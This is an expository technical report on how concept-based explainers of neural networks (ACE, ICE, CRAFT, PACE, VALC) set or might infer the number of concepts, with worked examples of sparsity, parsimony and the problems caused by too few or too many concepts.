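# Choosing how many concepts to explain a model with: fixed and non-parametric numbers of concepts

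## Concept-based explanations and what their number of concepts counts

A concept-based explanation describes how a neural network arrives at its outputs in terms of patterns a person can recognise, such as "striped texture" or "long wing". It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, which develops tools for inspecting models too complex to understand directly. Most of these tools score the raw input, giving each pixel of an image or each word of a text a number for how much it contributed to the output. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that such scores show users which part of an image mattered but not what about that part mattered.

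*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment that compared pixel-based and concept-based explanations. Researchers trained image classifiers on captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a cab with the word "cab" along the bottom edge. One classifier relied on the object and another on the caption, and fifty people recruited online had to work out which was which. With pixel scores, 52% of them got it right, about what guessing would give. With concept scores, they almost always got it right. However, the researchers had picked the concepts beforehand, so the participants were given the relevant ones. When nobody knows the relevant concepts, a method has to find them, and someone or something has to decide how many there are.

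### Concepts as patterns in embeddings

A neural network processes an input in stages, and at each stage it represents the input as a list of numbers called an embedding. A vision transformer, a common type of image model, cuts a picture into small square patches and computes an embedding for each one. In the widely used "Base" version, an embedding has 768 numbers, so each patch becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space. A concept here is a pattern among these points that an explainer (the method that produces the explanation) presents to a person as one unit. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) calls the notion "elusive to define", and in practice the definition follows from the geometry a method uses.

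Many methods represent a concept as a direction in a model's embedding space. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane. The researcher then moves the embeddings of all zebra pictures, for example, slightly along this vector and records the fraction for which the network's zebra score rises. Sparse autoencoders also produce directions. They are small networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a few elements of a large learned dictionary, and each element gives one direction.

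Other methods treat a concept as a cluster or region. This relaxes the assumption that a concept's examples lie on one side of a plane, and requires only that they sit together in groups. Poeta and colleagues report cases in which the regional version finds a strong link between a concept and a class but the directional version finds a weak one.

A concept can also be a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (Wang, Tan and Wang, 2024) presents PACE, an explainer for vision transformers in which each concept is a Gaussian with a centre and a spread. An image patch can then belong mostly to one concept and a little to another.

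The number of concepts, K, is therefore the number of vectors, groups or clouds. If experts list the attributes ("hooked beak", "green feathers"), K is the length of the list. This report deals with the difficulty of choosing K when an algorithm extracts the concepts from unlabelled embeddings, since most such algorithms need K before they can start.

### Explaining a finished model or building one on concepts

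Post-hoc methods explain an existing network without changing it. Other methods build the concepts into the network, as a layer that every prediction has to pass through. The best known of these is the concept bottleneck model, which first estimates which concepts are present in the picture and then predicts the class from those estimates alone.

A post-hoc explainer does not reduce the model's accuracy, but, as Poeta and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that the network uses the concepts in the explanation. A bottleneck model uses its concepts by construction, though they may still be hard to interpret. Changing the number of concepts, K, therefore changes only the description in a post-hoc explanation, whereas in a bottleneck model it changes the classifier itself, including its accuracy. Most of the difficulty in inferring K concerns the post-hoc case, where the description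 has to fit existing embeddings.

### One decision stated through three concepts

Wang and colleagues applied PACE to a vision transformer that classifies photographs of 200 bird species. They show ocean background, brown feather and long wing as the three predominant concepts for the black-footed albatross. PACE computes each concept as a cloud in embedding space. Readers see the five image patches closest to each cloud's centre, and people name the concepts by looking at those patches.

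Suppose the explainer assigns a photograph the activations 0.5 for ocean background, 0.3 for brown feather and 0.2 for long wing. A linear classifier that takes these concepts as input has learned the weights 2, 3 and 4 for "albatross", so albatross scores 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. The weights for "rusty blackbird" are 0, 1 and 0, so it scores 0.3. The classifier picks albatross, and the three terms in its score are the explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes concept-based explanation in general as these two steps, first from input to concepts and then from concepts to class with a linear classifier.

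The largest summand in this example is the sea, so a user would have reason to suspect that the network might fail on an albatross standing in a meadow. A heat map over the pixels could also suggest this, but less clearly. Someone would have to test the network on such pictures to find out.

These explanations are useful only if the concepts account for what the network predicts, a property called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues measure it by fitting a logistic regression from the concept activations to the network's predicted labels and checking its accuracy on new images. On the bird photographs, PACE reaches 0.56. They consider even 0.50 very high for a linear model with about 200 classes, and add that a more flexible model could score better. Still, the regression predicts a different species from the network for about 44% of the photographs.

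Yeh and colleagues describe a related measure, completeness. It takes the best accuracy a classifier can reach on the true labels from the concept scores alone, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and divides the result by the original model's accuracy minus the same baseline. A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to recover the model's performance. In their example, a model takes *m* independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. With one concept per feature, completeness is 1. If a single concept is missing, the remaining *m* − 1 predict the output no better than random guessing, and completeness falls to 0. Real networks are rarely this sensitive to one missing concept, but the example shows that an explanation with almost all of the concepts isn't always almost as good as one with all of them.

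### Three different counts

The albatross explanation has three concepts, but PACE ran with K = 100. Three quantities are easy to confuse: the number of concepts in the whole explanation (K), the number active for one input, and the number shown in a figure.

The number active for one input is a matter of sparsity. An explanation is sparse if only a few of the K concepts have a noticeable activation for any one image. Wang and colleagues define it as the fraction of activations near zero:

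$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(|\theta_k| < \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the activation of concept *k* for the image. The sum counts the activations below a small threshold $\epsilon$, which the authors set at 0.1/K. Multiplying the remaining fraction of activations by K gives the approximate number of active concepts per image.

| Image set | Classes | K | Sparsity | Active per image (approx.) | Concepts in the figures |
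|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic colour squares | 2 | 100 | 0.97 | 3 | 4 |
| Flowers | 102 | 100 | 0.48 | 52 | 4 |
| Cars | 196 | 100 | 0.49 | 51 | 3 per class |
| Birds | 200 | 100 | 0.63 | 37 | 3 per class |

The figures for the photographs thus show only a small part of the active concepts. Many of these concepts must be weak. Activations sum to 1, so the average share of an active concept in a flower picture is about 2%, and a concept counts as active with a share as low as 0.1%. Showing readers only the strongest few is sensible, but the short list doesn't mean that the whole explanation is small.

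Because sparsity is a fraction, it also depends on K itself. On the flowers, LIME, an older method that scores parts of the input, comes out ahead of PACE, with 0.54 against 0.48. For this comparison, however, LIME's output counts as a vector of 768 quasi-concepts, one for each dimension of the embedding. A sparsity of 0.54 then leaves about 353 of them active, against 52 for PACE. (The threshold shrinks as K grows, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the gap is nearly sevenfold.)

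### Sparse without being parsimonious, and the reverse

An explanation is parsimonious if K, the number of concepts in the whole set, is small. Parsimony is a property of the explanation for the dataset, whereas sparsity is a property of the explanation for one image. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy cases of three images each.

In one case, four concepts are used to explain three images. The images have the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so each image uses exactly one concept, and the explanation is sparse. The first three concepts are centred on the embeddings of the three images. The fourth is centred at the average of the other three centres, and no image uses it. This fourth concept is redundant, so the explanation is not parsimonious.

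The other case has three concepts, with activations (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every image uses two of the three concepts, so the explanation is not sparse. Each centre lies halfway between the embeddings of two images, and no concept duplicates another. The authors consider this explanation parsimonious.

They do not mention a further consequence of the four-concept case. Its sparsity is 3/4, and deleting the unused fourth concept lowers this to 2/3 without changing how any image is explained. A researcher who tuned K to maximise sparsity would therefore have an incentive to keep useless concepts, so sparsity is not a substitute for parsimony and can even work against it.

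Parsimony also has two meanings in the paper. In the toy cases, it means that no concept is redundant. In the main results, it is just the value of K, which is 100 for PACE and 768 for the methods tied to the embedding size. The two meanings diverge on the synthetic colour squares, where K was also 100 although the dataset contains only four colours on a black background. Whether a given K is small enough depends on how varied the embeddings are, which the user typically does not know in advance.

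### What "non-parametric" means

Statisticians call models that do not fix such a number beforehand "non-parametric". Gimpel (2017), in the university lecture *Introduction to Bayesian Nonparametrics for NLP*, warns against reading this as "no parameters". These models do have parameters, and can add more as more data come in. Gimpel lists the ordinary Gaussian mixture as parametric because the user sets the number of clouds.

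Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, compare two ways to choose the number of clusters. The traditional approach fits several models with different numbers of clusters, then picks one by a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The Bayesian non-parametric approach fits one model, which estimates the number of clusters from the observed data and allows later data to form new ones. Orbanz and Teh (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, define such a model as having infinitely many dimensions available and using finitely many of them for any finite sample.

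A non-parametric explainer infers the number of concepts, K, and allows K to grow with the data. A method can meet the first condition without the second. For example, a method that starts with 50 concepts and switches off 30 infers a K of 20, but its K can never exceed 50, however much data is added.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) use "nonparametric" in a different sense in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. They prove that, if the classes in a dataset differ enough in the concepts they involve, one can recover the hidden concepts behind the data, up to their order and a rescaling of each (which need not be linear). "Nonparametric" here means that the proof assumes no particular type of concept, no linear or other specific functional form, and no parametric family of distributions. The number of concept variables is part of the set-up, and the theorem does not give a procedure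 for finding it.

A looser usage appears in Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, who build a classifier for signals such as brain recordings and give it what they call a non-parametric concept vocabulary. They obtain this vocabulary by fitting a Gaussian mixture with 8, 16 or 32 components, a range they chose so that people could still read the result. The label seems to refer to the path from signal to concept, which is deterministic and involves no training on class labels. In Gimpel's sense the vocabulary is parametric. (The paper also writes M for the number of concepts and uses K for the number of segments in a signal.)

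Wang and colleagues use the word in the sense adopted here when they describe the limits of their method, PACE. They write that PACE, like existing methods, assumes a fixed number of concepts, and they leave to future work a non-parametric explainer that "automatically determines the number of concepts".

That sentence raises the questions of how to infer K and what an inferred K would describe. A non-parametric model infers the number from a particular sample, so the result depends on the images as well as the network. Gershman and Blei cluster people's response times in a decision task, and they caution in a footnote that the clusters might correspond to distinct cognitive processes, but that further experiments would be needed to establish that those processes exist. The same caution applies to clusters in a neural network's embeddings.

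## How explainers fix the number of concepts before they are fitted

Like most earlier explainers, PACE uses a fixed number of concepts, K. ACE sorts embeddings into K groups, ICE and CRAFT describe each embedding as a sum of K parts, and PACE and VALC fit K probability distributions.

### ACE: K groups of image segments

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* so that people would no longer have to collect example pictures for every concept. ACE explains one class at a time. It cuts the images of that class into segments at several resolutions to capture both small details and large parts. It then enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, fills the empty space with a plain background value, and passes the result through the network to get an embedding.

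The k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into K clusters. It starts with K provisional centres, so K must be chosen before the algorithm runs. It then repeatedly assigns every embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings, until the assignments no longer change. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that the final centres serve as the concept vectors.

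*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, uses k-means to sort each class's image segments into 10 concepts by default. The segments come from 50 images per class, each segmented three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. This gives about 7,250 segments per class, or roughly 725 per concept. Users can change all of these numbers in the interface.

K is an upper limit on the number of concepts ACE finds, because a clean-up step discards some clusters, such as those whose segments all come from one image. The clean-up can remove a meaningless cluster, but it cannot separate two concepts that k-means has merged. Ghorbani and colleagues noted that the same settings might not suit every class, since nature scenes may contain fewer concepts than city scenes. They proposed tuning the settings for each class in future work.

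### ICE and CRAFT: K parts that add up

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a segment showing both grass and a paw has to count as one or the other. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid this with their explainer ICE, which replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, use the same technique. Both methods stack the embeddings into a matrix A and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices:

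$$A \approx UW, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times p}, \quad U \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times K}, \quad W \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times p}$$

Each of the *n* rows of A is the embedding of one piece of an image and contains *p* numbers. Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept the corresponding piece contains. The algorithm looks for the U and W, with no negative entries, that minimize the squared difference between A and UW. This restriction suits networks whose activations are never negative, and it means concepts can add to one another but not cancel.

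For example, suppose embeddings have three numbers and K = 2, with "saw blade" as (2, 0, 1) and "vegetation" as (0, 3, 1). A piece with the coefficients 0.5 and 2 has the approximate embedding 0.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (1, 6, 2.5). Each piece has K coefficients and there are K concept vectors, so the shapes of U and W aren't fixed until someone chooses K.

ICE and CRAFT fill the rows of A differently. ICE makes a row from each position in the grid of activations that the network computes for an image. CRAFT takes random crops of the images and makes a row from each crop by averaging the activations over it. CRAFT also selects images by the class the network predicted, not by their correct label, so that the explanation covers the network's mistakes too.

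Changing K in such a factorisation changes the concepts themselves as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions one by one, in order of how much of the variation in the data they capture. PCA with 11 directions keeps the first 10 and adds one, whereas non-negative factorisation computes a new set of concept vectors each time K increases. A run with K = 10 therefore gives different concepts from the 10 most important ones in a run with K = 25.

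CRAFT can partly compensate for a K that is too small. Networks tend to merge the embeddings of a class in layers closer to the output, so a concept from a late layer can mix several things that an earlier layer keeps apart. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, computes their embeddings at an earlier layer, and factorises those embeddings into sub-concepts.

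Fel and colleagues tested this splitting on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts. In the first test, participants picked out which of five crops from one class belonged to a different concept. With sub-concepts, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among the non-experts and from 70% to 75% among the experts, though the experts' gain could be due to chance. In the second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. People would usually choose the narrower group in such a comparison, since its members resemble one another more.

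Splitting a concept lets the explanation grow where a reader finds it unclear. Replacing one of 25 concepts with three sub-concepts gives 27. However, a person decides which concepts to split, and each new factorisation needs its own number of parts.

### PACE and VALC: K Gaussian distributions

PACE starts from an imagined recipe for producing the embeddings of an image, then works backwards from the real embeddings to the recipe's unknown quantities. For image *m*, the recipe has these steps:

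1. Draw a list of concept proportions $\theta_m$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ also has K entries, and small values favour lists in which a few concepts dominate.
2. For each patch *j*, draw a concept index $z_{mj}$ between 1 and K, using the proportions $\theta_m$ as probabilities.
3. Draw the patch's embedding $e_{mj}$ from the Gaussian of that concept, which has the centre $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ (its spread in every direction).
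4. Draw the network's predicted label from a linear classifier that sees only the average of the patches' concept indices.
5. Draw a yes-or-no answer to whether the image and a slightly altered copy come from the same original, again from their concepts.

The fourth step pushes PACE towards concepts that help predict what the network does, and the fifth towards concepts that stay the same when the image changes slightly. PACE also uses the network's attention weights, which indicate how much each patch contributes to the final representation. In an image of 197 patches, a patch with a weight of 0.2 counts as about 39 patches.

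Computing the exact probabilities of the hidden quantities is intractable, so Wang and colleagues use variational inference. This technique replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one and adjusts the simpler one's parameters to maximise a lower bound on how probable the observed data are. PACE has two sets of such parameters. $\phi_{mjk}$ is the probability that patch *j* belongs to concept *k*, and $\gamma_{mk}$ measures the strength of concept *k* in the whole image. The update for a patch is

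$$\phi_{mjk} \propto \frac{1}{|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}} \exp\Big[\Psi(\gamma_{mk}) - \Psi\Big(\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\gamma_{mk'}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}a_{mj}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^{T}\Sigma_k^{-1}(e_{mj}-\mu_k) + \tfrac{1}{J}c_{mk}\Big]$$

Here $a_{mj}$ is the attention weight, J is the number of patches, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves roughly like a logarithm. The two $\Psi$ terms favour concepts already strong in the image. The next term penalises concepts whose centre is far from the patch's embedding, relative to the concept's spread. The last term, $c_{mk}$, stands for the contributions of the predicted label and the altered copy. PACE then rescales the K values so they sum to 1.

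The update for the image adds up its patches:

$$\gamma_{mk} = \alpha_k + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}$$

In an example with three concepts and $\alpha_k$ = 0.1, an image has four patches of equal attention (0.25 each). Two patches belong to the first concept, one is split equally between the first and second, and one belongs to the third. The concepts' strengths are 0.725, 0.225 and 0.35. Dividing these by their sum, 1.3, gives proportions of about 0.56, 0.17 and 0.27, which are the image's explanation.

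After updating all the images, PACE updates the concepts themselves:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^{T}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}}$$

Each centre moves to the weighted average of the embeddings that belong to it, and each covariance becomes the weighted spread of those embeddings. This resembles k-means, except that a patch can belong to several concepts at once and each concept has a shape as well as a position. PACE repeats the two stages for a set number of rounds. To explain new images, it keeps the K Gaussians fixed and updates only $\phi$ and $\gamma$.

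K is a dimension of every array in this procedure. For the bird photographs, with 768 numbers per embedding, 200 classes and K = 100, the sizes are as follows:

| Quantity | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ | K | 100 |
| Strengths $\gamma_m$, per image | K | 100 |
| Patch probabilities $\phi_m$, per image | 197 × K | 19,700 |
| Centres $\mu$ | K × 768 | 76,800 |
| Covariance matrices $\Sigma$ | K × 768 × 768 | 58,982,400 |
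| Weights for predicting the label | K × 200 | 20,000 |
| Weights for recognising the altered copy | K | 100 |

To add a concept during fitting, PACE would have to enlarge all of these arrays and find starting values for the new entries. Its updates have no step for adding or removing a concept. In the four-patch example, a fourth concept to which no patch belongs would still keep its starting strength of 0.1, so it would make up about 7% of the image's explanation. A smaller $\alpha$ would shrink that share, but the concept would remain in the arrays.

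In *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) apply the same design to language models. Their method, VALC, replaces images with documents and patches with words, and omits the steps for the predicted label and the altered copy. Each of the K Gaussians describes a cluster of word embeddings. In one example, BERT assigns a biology document to social science, and VALC attributes the mistake to a concept about economics. VALC has the same arrays for concepts, documents and words, so K appears in the same places.

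### Where 10, 25 and 100 came from

| Explainer | What it groups or decomposes | Separate set for each class? | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, as run in *ConceptExplainer* | Image segments | Yes | 10 by default |
| ICE | Positions in the activation grid | Yes | 5 to 50; 10 in the study with people |
| CRAFT | Image crops | Yes | 25 |
| PACE | Image patches | No | 100 |
| VALC | Words | No | 100 |

The last column mixes numbers of concepts per class with numbers for all classes together. CRAFT finds 25 concepts for each class, so it would need 5,000 to explain all 200 bird species, whereas PACE uses 100 for all the species.

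Zhang and colleagues varied K from 5 to 50 in steps of 5 to measure its effect on how well ICE reproduces a network's predictions. For their study with people, they used 10 concepts per class and showed participants only the five with the highest weights. Fel and colleagues set K to 25 in all their experiments with CRAFT, which they mention in passing in an appendix about computing gradients.

Wang and colleagues explain more fully how they chose the number of concepts, K, for PACE. They found in preliminary results that a smaller K was not enough to learn the significant concepts in the images, and that a larger one tended to make concepts redundant. They chose 100 for every dataset to balance capturing enough detail against overfitting, and cite CRAFT as a precedent. But CRAFT's experiments used 25 concepts for a single class, so they support neither the choice of 100 nor its use for a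 whole dataset.

The VALC paper justifies its K of 100 with almost the same sentence about balance, citing two methods for finding topics in text, BERTopic and CETopic. Wang and colleagues use this K for 2,225 BBC news articles in five categories, 16,309 newsgroup posts in twenty, and M10, a collection whose documents average only six words. The same K would suit all three collections only by coincidence.

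Wang and colleagues' Color dataset of synthetic colour squares is the only case where the intended number of concepts is known. That number is four, but PACE was given 100. They built each picture from a two-by-two grid of pixels, coloured red and yellow for one class and green and blue for the other, then enlarged it with gradual transitions between colours and added noise.

PACE's four leading concepts matched the four colours, and its faithfulness was 1.00. Neither result shows that 100 concepts were far more than the dataset needed. The designers chose four colours, but the network's embeddings may form more than four clusters, since the transitions may have created intermediate colours that need their own concepts. Even so, it is hard to see what the other 96 concepts would describe in such pictures.

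The parsimony score does not show the excess either, because it is just the preset K, which is 100 for both PACE and CRAFT. Setting K to 50 would have halved PACE's score, whatever images it processed.

### Why the fit cannot choose K

Fitting already searches for the best centres, coefficients and assignments, so it might seem natural to let it search for the best K as well. A small example shows what would happen. Take six embeddings with a single number each: 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. K-means minimises the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres. The best result for each K is:

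| K | Clusters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21} | 401.5 |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {10, 11, 20, 21} | 101.5 |
| 3 | {0, 1}, {10, 11}, {20, 21} | 1.5 |
| 4 | Two pairs and two single points | 1.0 |
| 5 | One pair and four single points | 0.5 |
| 6 | Six single points | 0 |

With K = 3, the centres are 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5, and every point is 0.5 away from its centre. Six squared distances of 0.25 make 1.5. Most people would say that there are three clusters, but the error keeps falling, and an algorithm that minimised it over K as well would choose six. The "explanation" would then be a copy of the data. (With K = 2, the pairs around 10 and 20 could equally well have stayed apart, with the pairs around 0 and 10 merged instead.)

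With any data, the lowest achievable error keeps falling as K grows, until every distinct point has its own centre. If one more centre is added to the best clustering with K centres, at a point that is not already at a centre, that point's error drops to zero and no other point's error rises. The best clustering with K + 1 centres therefore has strictly lower error. In practice, k-means can get stuck in a poor clustering, so a run with more centres may fit worse than a run with fewer, but this failure of the search is not evidence for the smaller K.

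The same argument applies to factorisation. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that ACE, ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all minimise the squared difference between the activations A and a product of two matrices, U and W, under different constraints. K-means, for instance, requires every row of U to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In non-negative factorisation, adding a concept with a coefficient of zero everywhere leaves the error unchanged, so the best fit with K + 1 concepts is at least as good as the best fit with K. Once K reaches *p*, the length of an embedding, the error can be zero, because W can be the identity matrix and U a copy of A. The "concepts" are then the network's individual activations.

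Adding a Gaussian to a mixture cannot make the best fit worse, because splitting an existing Gaussian into two identical copies that share its weight leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Moving the copies apart usually improves the fit. The fit can even improve without limit if a Gaussian shrinks around a single data point. The appendix to VALC describes a prior distribution that guards against this kind of breakdown by keeping the centres and spreads from taking extreme values.

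Besides fit, PACE's objective includes a Dirichlet distribution that influences the proportions, but it has no penalty for the Gaussians themselves. Each additional Gaussian brings 768 adjustable numbers for its centre and 295,296 for its covariance matrix, and the updates use them to fit the embeddings as closely as possible. An objective can include a penalty for extra concepts, but someone has to choose its size. In the six-point example, a person might stop at K = 3 because the next cluster reduces the error by only 0.5, after the previous one reduced it by 100. The elbow rule relies on this kind of judgement about how much improvement justifies another cluster.

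Measures that compare the explainer with the network can have the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations matched its original predictions more often as K increased from 5 to 50. They suggest that the required fidelity could determine the explainer's settings automatically. Users would then have to choose a fidelity instead of K, and a higher fidelity would generally give them more concepts.

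Their study with people also suggests that a closer fit is not necessarily easier to understand. PCA reproduced the predictions best. But when participants had to match a highlighted image region with one of five concepts from a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet, they chose correctly 38% of the time with PCA and 74% with non-negative factorisation, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The study compared the methods only at K = 10, so it does not show how changing K affects understanding.

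### What speaks for a fixed K

A fixed K makes methods easier to compare. A method with 50 concepts could beat one with 20 simply because more concepts allow a closer fit. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and non-negative factorisation on ten ImageNet classes. K-means had a sparsity of 0.95, which corresponds to one active concept out of 20. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means). To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different parts of the data and matched each concept from one run with its closest counterpart in another. PCA was the least stable. This matching is simplest when both runs return the same number of concepts, because otherwise some concepts have no counterpart.

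A comparison at equal K is still not entirely fair. With 20 clusters, k-means can describe a piece of an image in only 20 ways, whereas factorisation can combine its 20 concepts in different amounts. Zhang and colleagues point out that clustering may need more concepts to reach the same fidelity. CRAFT was designed for one class at a time, so it may also not perform at its best with the 100 concepts used in the comparison with PACE.

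Users also know in advance how much computation fitting will take. In the VALC paper, Wang and colleagues give the computational complexity as $O(TKd^2)$, where T is the number of passes through the data and *d* is the length of an embedding, so doubling K doubles the computation. They report that three passes are enough and that training takes at most a few hours on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Memory use is equally predictable, since K determines the sizes of all the arrays. Trying many values of K takes much more computation. The evaluation of ICE, with ten values of K, three methods and two image collections, took about 1,000 hours of computing.

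The third advantage is that the reader controls the explanation's length. Someone has to look at each concept's example images and work out what they have in common. At five images per concept, 10 concepts mean 50 images and 100 concepts mean 500. An auditor with one afternoon may reasonably ask for ten concepts, even if the embeddings contain more structure than ten concepts can describe. Fitting many concepts and showing only the strongest would also give a short list, but it would leave out whatever the remaining concepts contribute to the prediction. With a small K, the method instead describes all the embeddings with a few concepts, though more coarsely.

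## What goes wrong with too few or too many concepts

An explanation can mislead readers if K, the number of concepts, is too small or too large. If K is too small, the explainer merges different patterns or leaves some out. If K is too large, it presents one pattern as several near-copies, and some of its concepts may be meaningless to people.

### Merged and missing patterns

K-means assigns every embedding to a cluster, so when K is too small it merges distinct groups. In the six-point example, K = 2 put 10, 11, 20 and 21 into one cluster centred at 15.5, where there are no data. The two points nearest that centre are 11 and 20. If the points around 10 are patches of grass and those around 20 are patches of fur, the reader sees one patch of each as examples of the same concept and can't name it.

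A missing pattern is harder to notice, because the concepts in the explanation may all look fine and someone has to know what else should be there. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) report such a case in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, deer and truck. They trained an image classifier together with a set of concepts, without concept labels. A layer computes one number per concept from the classifier's embedding, and the system is trained so that its other parts can rebuild the picture and predict the class from these numbers.

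Sarkar and colleagues trained versions with 5, 10 and 15 concepts and looked at the pictures that activated each concept most. Most concepts matched a single class. The version with 5 concepts left out much of the dataset. Only the version with 15 had a concept for deer, but it also had two concepts each for horses, trucks and automobiles.

Omission and duplication can occur at the same K, even when K equals the number of classes, which is the natural choice for someone who knows that number. With ten classes, the version with ten concepts had none for deer, so if each concept matched one class, at least two must have matched the same class.

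None of this showed in the classifier's accuracy, which was 91.51% with 5 concepts, 91.68% with 10 and 91.58% with 15. The largest gap is 17 of the 10,000 test images. This is unsurprising, because the classifier predicts directly from the embedding and the concepts sit on a side branch. Accuracy from the concepts alone would be more informative, but Sarkar and colleagues report it for 10 concepts (90.86%) and not for 5 or 15.

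A merged concept can reflect what the network learned rather than a K that is too small. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) compared explanations of a bird classifier with the features that ornithologists use to identify each species. For the white-crowned sparrow, their method put the orange beak and the black-striped crown into one concept, although experts list them separately. For the Bohemian waxwing, it split the white wing stripes, which experts treat as one feature, into two concepts. The network was trained only on species names, so training may not have taught it to separate a beak and a crown that always appear together. Separating them in the explanation would suit an ornithologist better but might describe the network less accurately.

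### Near-copies and divided importance

The importance of a concept is how much it contributes to a prediction. Suppose an explainer has one concept for stripes, which contributes 0.6 to a network's zebra score, and one for grass, which contributes 0.4. With a larger K, the explainer splits stripes into three concepts, for example because the stripes on the legs, neck and flank have slightly different embeddings. If each contributes 0.2, the total is still 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the explanation predicts the network's output as well as before.

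But grass now ranks first, so a reader who looks only at the top concept will conclude that the network recognises zebras mainly by their background. A reader who sees all four concepts and notices that three show stripes can add those three up and get 0.6 again, but this becomes difficult when the copies are scattered through a list of 100. If an explainer shows only its top five concepts, as ICE did in its study with people, the copies either take up three of the five places or are not shown.

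Importance can shrink even further if it measures how much accuracy falls when a concept is removed and the classifier retrained. If the three copies carry the same information, removing any one of them costs nothing, and all three look unimportant. Removing all of them together would reveal how much the network depends on stripes. (Sparse autoencoders with large dictionaries also split patterns in this way.)

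Some surplus concepts are copies of others, and some have no meaning that a reader can find. These two problems can vary independently. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several explainers with 20 concepts each and had a language model judge the results. On a collection of real and fake news from Twitter, the older explainer ConceptSHAP produced 16 concepts with a clear meaning, more than any other method, but only 6 of its 20 concepts were distinct.

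### Experiments that varied the number

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of concepts in ECO-Concept, their classifier that, like a concept bottleneck model, predicts from its concepts alone. They tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and citations from scientific papers. To assess a concept, they showed a language model the passages that most activated that concept and asked it to summarise what the passages had in common, or to answer that it found no relation.

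Classification accuracy hardly changed with K, but above 20 concepts, the share with a clear meaning and the share that were distinct both fell. This resembles the CIFAR-10 result from four years earlier, which used pictures instead of text and the authors' own judgement instead of a language model's. Sun and colleagues also checked whether people agreed with the language model, and 42 participants gave its summaries average ratings between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5.

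Adding concepts can increase the number of meaningful ones even as their share falls. If 65% of 20 concepts are meaningful, there are 13. If the share dropped to 40% with 50 concepts, there would be 20, but a reader would have to discard the other 30. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easily the reader can recognise the useless ones. Even at a moderate K of 20, between 3 and 8 concepts had no clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

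Kondapaneni and colleagues compared their results with features defined by experts, which is a more objective standard. They outlined two to four of these features per species in 300 photographs of five bird species. Their method starts with heat maps that show which parts of a photograph matter to each of the 300 most relevant neurons. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to condense these maps into a smaller number of components, which are also heat maps. The score for a feature is the area where it overlaps with its best-matching component, divided by the area the two cover together.

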